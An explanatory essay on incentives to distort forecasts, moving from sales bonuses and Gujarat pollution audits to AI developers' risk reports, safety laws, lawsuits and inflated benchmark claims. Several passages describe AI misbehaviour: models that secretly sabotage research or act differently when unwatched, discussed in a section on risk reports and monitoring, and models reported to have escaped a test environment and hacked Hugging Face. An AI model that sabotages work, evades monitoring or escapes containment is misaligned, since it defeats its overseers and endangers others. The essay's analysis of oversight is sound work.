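In each column, the forecast that matches sales pays best. She also earns more by selling more, whatever she forecast, so she has no reason to stop once she reaches the target.

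If she's unsure what she will sell, raising the forecast by one unit gains her $10 if sales reach it and loses her $10 if they don't, so she chooses the figure she has an even chance of reaching. If the company deducted $50 instead of $30, she would choose a figure she had a 75% chance of reaching. Headquarters needs to know this so that it doesn't mistake a cautious forecast for a best guess.

An outside interest distorts this scheme too. If each unit she forecasts also brings her extra stock that she values at $5, she gains $15 per additional unit forecast when sales reach that level and loses $5 when they don't, so she picks a figure she has a 25% chance of reaching.

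The scheme can also tempt her to delay sales. An unexpected order is worth $10 to her this year, but $20 next year if she can hold it back and include it in her next forecast.

### Charging for forecast errors

Scheele, Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker tested a simpler scheme that pays a bonus for each unit sold and charges for each unit of forecast error. In the main laboratory experiment, 32 students played salespeople and 32 played production planners. Each salesperson saw an estimate of demand, which averaged about 100 units, and sent a forecast to a planner, who decided how much to produce. Actual demand differed from the estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30.

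| Bonus per unit sold | Charge per unit forecast too high | Charge per unit forecast too low | Distortion predicted for selfish players | Average distortion observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | – | +40.7 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | – | +13.3 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | +44.0 | +6.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | +20.2 | +3.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | +38.4 | +1.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | +15.7 | −8.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | −16.7 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 0.0 | −14.8 |

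(For the first two schemes, the theory gives no single figure, because planners can't fully infer demand from a selfish player's forecast.)

The first scheme paid a linear bonus without a target, as Jensen recommends. Salespeople still inflated their forecasts by about 41 units, because a higher forecast gave them more stock to sell. A charge of 3 per unit of forecast error reduced the inflation to about 13 units, although the bonus was also slightly smaller.

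In theory, a selfish salesperson still inflates forecasts somewhat when the charges for high and low forecasts are equal. To remove the inflation, the charge for forecasting too high has to exceed the charge for forecasting too low, in this experiment by exactly the sales bonus. When Scheele tried this in the last two schemes, salespeople forecast about 15 to 17 units too low. She attributes this to people reacting more strongly to a charge than to a bonus of the same size. Her model also includes a dislike of lying, which moves forecasts towards the honest figure and helps explain why other schemes produced less inflation than the theory predicted. The average forecast was closest to the honest figure with charges of 6 and 4. The University of Cologne's summary, *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy*, concludes that penalising high forecasts more than low ones gives the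 best results.

That conclusion relies on averages. Individual distortions had a standard deviation of 14 units with charges of 6 and 4, compared with 12 when both charges were 10. A planner who knew the average bias could probably have learned slightly more from the forecasts made under equal charges, even though they were less honest on average.

### The pilot at the drug company

The drug company whose product managers forecast too high tried a mild version of this in one large European country. From January 2010, forecast accuracy determined 6% of a product manager's bonus. The whole bonus was 12% of salary, so accuracy affected less than 1% of salary.

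| | 12 months before the announcement | Six months of planning | 12 months under the new bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, prescription medicines | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy, consumer products | 55.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Forecasts above actual sales, prescription | 58.0% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| Forecasts above actual sales, consumer | 68.6% | 61.1% | 55.4% |

Accuracy improved clearly for consumer products and slightly for prescription medicines. A government price cut had led wholesalers to postpone orders from May to June 2010. When Scheele excluded May and June from both years, the estimated gain for prescription medicines was 3.9 percentage points.

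The pilot had no comparison group, so something else may have improved the forecasts. Part of the improvement also came during the planning months, before bonuses changed, though the season may have affected those figures. The money was probably not the main influence. A head of product management said the crucial factor was that managers now had to discuss their results with their boss, and "nobody likes to present an objective that he did not meet".

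The company's accuracy measure could also have pushed forecasts down. It divided the error by actual sales, subtracted the result from 100%, and counted negative results as zero. For example, suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. An honest forecast of the average, 100, scores 0% if sales are 50 and 67% if they are 150, which averages 33%. A forecast of 50 scores 67% on average. Some of the fall in inflated forecasts could therefore come from a new downward distortion partly cancelling the old upward one.

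### Do penalties make forecasts defensive or vague?

A common objection to penalties is that forecasters will protect themselves instead of reporting what they think. The laboratory results support this objection: heavy charges for forecasting too high led salespeople to forecast too low. Banks that overstated their risk in calm years may similarly have been trying to avoid the higher capital multiplier.

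Defensive forecasts are partly the result of badly designed penalties. If a regulator punishes only understated risk, forecasters are safest overstating it, whereas a proper scoring rule penalizes errors in both directions. Scheele's results suggest setting the penalties by experiment, because a formula that assumes forecasters are selfish can overcorrect. A company can also ask for a best guess and a cautious figure separately, so nobody has to hide a safety margin in the best guess.

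Vagueness needs a different remedy, because a forecaster can give a range so wide that it never misses. The scoring rule can penalize width as well as misses. One proper rule for a 90% range sets the penalty at the range's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A manager who privately expects earnings of $0.95 to $1.05 a share but publishes $0.70 to $1.30 would get a penalty of 60 cents every time. The narrower range would get an average penalty of 14 cents if it missed one time in ten, by an average of two cents. No such rule can score a word like "low", so whoever asks for the forecast has to insist on numbers.

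The charges also penalize honest salespeople for errors they can't avoid. In the laboratory, demand differed from the best estimate by about 24 units on average, so with both charges at 10 per unit, an honest salesperson would lose about 240 units of the experiment's currency per round. A real company would have to raise fixed pay to keep its staff, and Scheele's model includes that expense.

### Who pays the auditor?

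Auditors can check some figures immediately instead of waiting for the outcome, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of what happens when the company does neither.

Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. The private auditors in the study were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently skipped some readings. An auditor who invents a reading knows he hasn't measured the pollution, even if he has no private estimate of it.

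The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. At roughly half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
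- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Real emissions therefore can't explain why the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Honest readings taken ten days apart would differ because pollution varies from day to day, but the differences wouldn't mostly favour the plant. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of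 readings as within the limits.

The new system reduced that false reporting by about 80%. The average gap between the auditors' and the colleges' readings shrank by about 70%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors' particle readings placed 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

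The plants responded by cutting pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which had the most to lose from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

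The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but the pay began at the same time for every plant under the new system. The changes probably also depended on one another. Repeat readings would be less effective if plants could still choose lenient auditors, as would assigning auditors at random if a plant could bribe its auditor without fear of a second reading.

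Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the four economists' research network. The new guidelines also require a second check on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### Ratings that the borrower buys

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, often have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because the company issuing the debt pays for the rating. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on them, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment affects the agencies' judgement.

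Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Honest disagreement about a company's prospects wouldn't obviously grow with the business at stake.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one rating agency assessed securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored the securities was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Some people at the agency therefore had better estimates than the ratings it sold. The monitoring team may have been more skilled or better informed, so this doesn't establish that the other team misreported its beliefs.

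Regulators have mostly let borrowers keep paying for their own ratings. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies must charge upfront. This stops a borrower from withholding payment after an unfavorable rating, but the borrower can still take its next issue to another agency. Assigning agencies at random could prevent that. Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy, because a college there could return to a plant within days, while an inaccurate rating may take years to detect.

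### Paying insiders to speak or to stay silent

Employees may know that a report is false and can expose it without waiting for an audit. In *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms*, Friebel and Guriev (2004) use a theoretical model to explain why employees often stay silent.

In one model, a chief executive wants to report higher earnings than the company has made. Each division manager sees only her own results, so she is most likely to have proof of the lie when her division has done badly. If the chief executive claims that every division succeeded, the manager of one that failed knows otherwise. She can threaten to tell outsiders, and the chief executive pays her to keep quiet.

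The hush money weakens her incentive to work. Suppose she would normally earn a $200,000 bonus for success and nothing for failure. If failure also gives her evidence worth $80,000 in hush money, she earns only $120,000 more by succeeding than by failing. The false report therefore damages the company even if investors never discover it.

The chief executive can also buy managers' silence in advance with stock options or other short-term incentives, so that they too gain from an inflated share price. Friebel and Guriev see signs of this at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after widespread accounting fraud. A vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman in a memo that mentioned "those of us who didn't get rich" in the preceding years. The memo didn't reach outsiders before the collapse.

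Rewarding whistleblowers raises the amount a chief executive must pay insiders to keep quiet. If concealment is worth $50 million to him and a regulator offers an informant $5 million, he can afford to outbid the regulator for one insider but not for twenty. Friebel and Guriev predicted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would reduce manipulation in a similar way. The Act would make it easier for insiders to speak and give auditors more reason to look, so top managers would have to share their gains with more people.

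Evidence on rewards is limited. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in American health care than in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim part of the money the government recovers, so the pattern suggests that rewards work, but health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

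Without such a reward, speaking up can pay poorly. A Coca-Cola executive named Whitley said the company had dismissed him for raising concerns about accounting fraud. He asked for $44.4 million and settled for $100,000, a severance package of $140,000 and his lawyers' fees. Coca-Cola also settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission and agreed to improve its compliance and disclosure.

These cases concern financial accounts, where an insider can point to a sale that never happened. A reward may also persuade someone to expose a distorted forecast, but she will still need evidence of what her colleagues believed, such as a draft, an email or another witness.

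## What do AI developers report, to whom, and what do they gain by distorting it?

AI developers are in much the same position as a bank that uses its own risk model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build their models, test them and judge how dangerous they are. That judgement helps determine which safeguards a model needs and when the company can sell it. But while a bank can check its value at risk against daily results, a developer has no such check on its estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon.

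Developers describe their models in six main kinds of report:

| Report | Who writes it | Who reads it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) | Research and safety staff | Customers, researchers, regulators | Whether customers trust the model and outsiders object to its release |
| Risk report (a written argument about how much risk the models pose, given their safeguards) | Safety staff | Regulators, directors and, often with redactions, the public | Whether the company can keep using or releasing the model as planned |
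| Threshold decision (a ruling on whether a model is dangerous enough for the company's own policy to require stronger safeguards) | Testing staff advise, executives decide | Directors, and later the public | Which safeguards the model gets, and whether its release has to wait |
| Board briefing | Executives | Directors | Whether the board questions or delays a plan |
| Incident notice | Security and legal staff | Government officials | Whether officials investigate or warn others |
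| Investor document | Executives, lawyers and bankers | Investors and securities regulators | Whether investors buy, and at what price |

The same test result can appear in all six, and the company may want each audience to interpret it differently. Board briefings are the hardest to study because companies don't publish them.

### What a risk report argues

Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) sets out what a report on such use should contain, drawing partly on reports developers had already published.

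They recommend a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It should cover the risk that the model will do harm on its own initiative and the risk that an employee will misuse or steal it. For each risk, the company considers means, motive and opportunity. For example, to assess whether a model might secretly sabotage the research it is helping with, the company would test how well it can program and hide what it is doing (means), run experiments in which it seems to be unwatched (motive), and examine its access to company systems and how its activity there is monitored (opportunity).

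Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so the company can argue that at least one is missing. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments about means will weaken as models improve. They think motive will matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when staff regularly try to defeat the controls.

Small distortions in the parts of a risk estimate can combine into a large one. Suppose a company privately believes there is a 90% chance that a model has the means for serious sabotage, a 10% chance that it has the motive and a 20% chance that it gets the opportunity. If these are independent, the risk is 1.8%. Halving the last two figures reduces it to 0.45%, though neither change looks dramatic on its own.

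The standard of comparison also leaves room for judgement. Delaney and colleagues want the company to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. But the internal model may itself be public next year, and later models would then be compared with it. If every new model is 10% riskier than the last, and nobody counts 10% as meaningful, the risk nearly doubles after seven models without the company ever reporting a problem. The guide calls for quarterly reports partly to catch small changes that accumulate, but this helps only if the company also compares each model with a fixed starting point.

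A company could easily distort some of the suggested evidence. Delaney and colleagues propose measuring the share of a company's software tasks that its model can complete, but they acknowledge that the result depends on how the company counts tasks and how much human help it allows. Employees' answers about how much AI speeds up their work depend on the wording of the questions.

The guide therefore recommends that companies present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, state their uncertainty, and explain why they left out any listed evidence. An unexplained omission could hide a bad result, as silence did for Dye's manufacturers. But these are only recommendations, and the laws in California and New York let developers decide most of what a risk report contains.

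### Where judgement enters a threshold decision

A capability threshold seems to work like a bank's limit on value at risk, but banking rules specify the probability, the period and how to count exceptions. AI developers usually make the equivalent choices themselves.

Developers first choose how thoroughly to test the model. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a dangerous task at least half the time. If the model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will record a score of 10%, well below the threshold, while one who allows ten attempts and counts any success will record about 65%. Better instructions, more time and extra software can also raise the score. A developer that wants a low score can therefore run a brief test and report the result truthfully.

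Someone then decides which tests count. If a model scores 30, 40, 45, 50 and 70 on five tests and the threshold is 50, its average of 47 is below the threshold but its best score is above it. An expert might discard the 70 because they honestly think the test was too easy, while a colleague might discard it to get the model released on time.

The burden of proof matters as much as the scores. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold, a company will add safeguards if its policy is to act whenever it can't rule this out, but not if it waits for proof.

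The people who make the final decision are usually also responsible for the company's commercial results. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal safety group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided, with a board committee overseeing them. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

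Two sincere teams could therefore reach opposite rulings on one model, which gives a company room to choose the ruling it prefers.

### Which distortion would pay?

The table lists what a developer could gain from each distortion. "Documented" means there is evidence that the gain exists, not that anyone has distorted a report to get it.

| Audience | Possible distortion | What the developer could gain | Status of the incentive |
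|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and regulators | Understate risk | Avoids costly safeguards or a delay | Documented |
| Investors buying shares | Overstate capability | More money at a higher price | Documented |
| Investors who might sue later | List every conceivable risk | A better defence in court | Documented |
| Customers | Understate risk | Protects the brand and sales | Documented |
| Customers | Overstate danger | Makes the product seem powerful | Conjectured |
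| Lawmakers | Overstate danger | Rules that hurt rivals more | Lobbying documented, motive conjectured |
| Regulators and rivals | Understate capability | Less scrutiny, or a hidden lead | Conjectured |

Delaying a new model would be costly for Anthropic. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company owes most of this whether or not it has a new model to sell. If a week's delay reduced that week's revenue by only 1%, the company would lose about $13 million.

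*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases. Those pauses are evidence that developers don't always act on the most convenient estimate, but they also confirm that an inconvenient one can delay a developer's testing and releases.

The two leaders mentioned the pauses while asking for tighter rules. OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It made the request after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Critics suspect that large developers exaggerate danger because they can afford rules that would ruin a smaller rival. A requirement that costs $50 million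 a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but could put a start-up out of business. However, executives who were sincerely alarmed, or who wanted to repair their reputation after the hack, would make the same request.

There is even less evidence that developers understate capability, and doing so would not always help them. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of their capability. The guide by Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, bases the need for a full report largely on whether an internal system is riskier than anything the developer has released, so a developer could avoid one by understating the system's capability. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because rivals could use them.

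The people who write the reports may share the company's incentives. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Friebel and Guriev's model suggests that shares and options can induce insiders to stay silent. Most technology companies offer them, presumably because they can also attract good staff.

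### What the law prohibits

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts for advice on governing AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were opaque in important areas. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information, outsiders can check it, and the law protects whistleblowers.

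The legislature passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, later that year. It took effect in January 2026 and prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not make false statements about whether they follow it. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

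The prohibition doesn't cover a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. In the terms used earlier, a developer that benefits itself by submitting a report *r* that differs from its private estimate *m* can't claim good faith. But a sincere developer can still break the law if its belief was unreasonable. This partly avoids the difficulty of proving what someone believed, and makes it riskier for a company to put its most optimistic executive in charge of the report.

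The weak point is the penalty, which the 2025 law caps at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In Becker's terms, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter a false statement that prevented a week's delay costing $13 million, even if detection were certain. But fines for several violations could add up, and a finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk might hurt it more than the fine. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

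Developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks making it so narrow was a mistake. Newsom has since signed two more bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

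New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law sets a minimum standard for a developer's safety plan. The developer must describe its approach and follow it, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

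SB 53 as passed doesn't require an outside audit either. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the value of these audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their tests.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests for information. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

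A code of practice explains how providers can comply with the Act. Providers that sign it must justify in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used the model, including to develop other models. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Delaney and colleagues think the Act and the code arguably cover models used only inside the company, though the text isn't clear.

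A federal law could change the American rules again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the proposed FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require more incident reporting, and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

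### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law. An engineer outside the safety team who thinks a published risk estimate is far too low may not know whether publishing it violated the law.

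Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter. This lets the board hear bad news without relying on managers who might want to soften it. The channel's value depends on staff believing it is anonymous, which may be difficult when only four people know about a test.

SB 53 offers no reward for reporting a false statement. But if the statement also misleads investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay the informant 10–30% of what it collects, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. Employees therefore have a stronger financial incentive to report a lie if it also misleads investors.

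### What directors have to ask

Anthropic and OpenAI operate through companies incorporated in Delaware, where courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must try in good faith to oversee the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak at an ice-cream maker, the state's supreme court let a lawsuit proceed that alleged the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The same reasoning would probably apply to catastrophic risk at an AI developer, because safety is as central to its business as food safety is to an ice-cream maker's.

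Directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, for example by setting up no reporting system or by knowingly ignoring warnings. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. Directors who receive regular, reassuring but false briefings will therefore usually be safe from liability, so they have a weaker legal reason to check reports than to ask for them.

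Anthropic's structure makes the briefings especially important. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a trust run by five people with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. A single share controlled by the co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the co-founders on these matters. The trustees have less to gain from a low risk estimate than ordinary shareholders do, but they presumably still rely on Anthropic's staff for the estimate.

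### What developers tell investors

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50. OpenAI remains private. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that investors were less interested than OpenAI had hoped, so it had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A company that needs to attract investors gains from any report that makes its next model look stronger, as the Japanese companies that needed to sell shares gained from a high profit forecast.

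American law treats the two companies' forecasts differently from those of an established public company. Since 1995, a safe harbour has protected listed companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecast qualifies if the company identifies it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that whoever made it knew it was false. Several appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect a forecast whatever its author believed, so the safe harbour can cover deliberate distortion. It doesn't apply to cases brought by the government.

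The US legal safe harbor for forward-looking statements excludes initial public offerings and companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It therefore didn't protect Anthropic's prospectus, and it doesn't now protect OpenAI's forecasts to private investors. Buyers can sue over a material false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that stated in a prospectus that it considered its model safe, and omitted the one test that suggested otherwise, could be liable.

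These rules reward a company for making few predictions and listing many dangers. Anthropic's filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The warnings quoted in the press give no probabilities, so they are as hard to disprove as a claim that a risk is "low".

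Readers have disagreed about whether Anthropic's prospectus emphasizes the dangers of AI or plays them down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* stressed the alarming language and noted that the company also presents itself as the best placed to handle the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to look like a normal company. Both readings are plausible because a company has to use its prospectus both to sell shares and to protect itself from lawsuits.

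On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its models were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outsiders will struggle to check whether he keeps this promise, because the company decides when it is confident. Now that Anthropic is listed, its ordinary forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour, and its managers will face the usual temptations to distort earnings guidance.

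### Investigations and lawsuits so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation into AI developers earlier in 2026. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a source who told Axios that the FTC wanted marketing materials and documents on incidents and safeguards, and planned to question top executives.

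Asking for both kinds of document could let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what their staff believed, much as the Senate did with JPMorgan's emails. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, since a claim can be legally deceptive even if the company believed it. The FTC seems to have brought no case against either company by early December.

States have moved faster. Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly violating consumer protection laws. California subpoenaed the company around the start of that month and sued it on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.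 OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and said it has strengthened its safeguards. California courts ask whether a business practice was likely to deceive the public, so the state may be able to win without proving what OpenAI's managers privately believed.

SB 53 may face a test over a missing report, which is much easier to prove than a dishonest estimate. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of its models.

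## Are AI developers' capability claims and forecasts inflated?

Developers gain when their models look capable to investors and customers. But outsiders can check a capability claim more easily than a risk estimate, because they can often run the same model on the same test. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mostly match outside results obtained under the same conditions. Inflation comes mainly from choosing favorable test conditions, publishing the best of several scores, and making invalid comparisons between scores.

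### One model, two scores

The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, gives two scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

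| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks before Astra's launch, makes a serious argument for the second harness. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The higher score matters to customers who use those settings, but anyone comparing different companies' models needs the lower one, because the official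 harness tests every model under the same conditions.

OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. Its results table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, an improvement of 55 percentage points over Sol, not 92. Opus 5's score also depended on the harness. It cleared every level with one that the chip maker Nvidia built.

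OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used its harness, but not that Sol hadn't. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat, so at least some readers accepted the comparison as presented. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the problem, since it had published an article in July about how much the harness changed Sol's score. Every number in the table was genuine, but a reasonable reader would have overestimated the improvement, which benefited OpenAI. This is closer to distortion than to honest error, although the footnote counts in OpenAI's favour.

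### Where company and outside figures agree

OpenAI and ARC Prize agree on what Astra scored under both sets of conditions. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the draft OpenAI sent to reporters gave Astra 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% is the result at high effort. OpenAI's stated rule was to report the highest score at any effort level. The six runs average 98.3%, so the rule added less than two points here, but it could add more on a test where scores vary widely.

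OpenAI also published outside results that made Astra look ordinary. Its table gave Astra 61.2 on the Intelligence Index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, behind three Anthropic models that scored up to 65.7. The Next Web reported the same standing from Artificial Analysis's own results. OpenAI presumably reprinted the firm's figure, so the two sources are not separate measurements, but the company didn't hide an unflattering score. The same page introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a claim more inflated than any number in the table.

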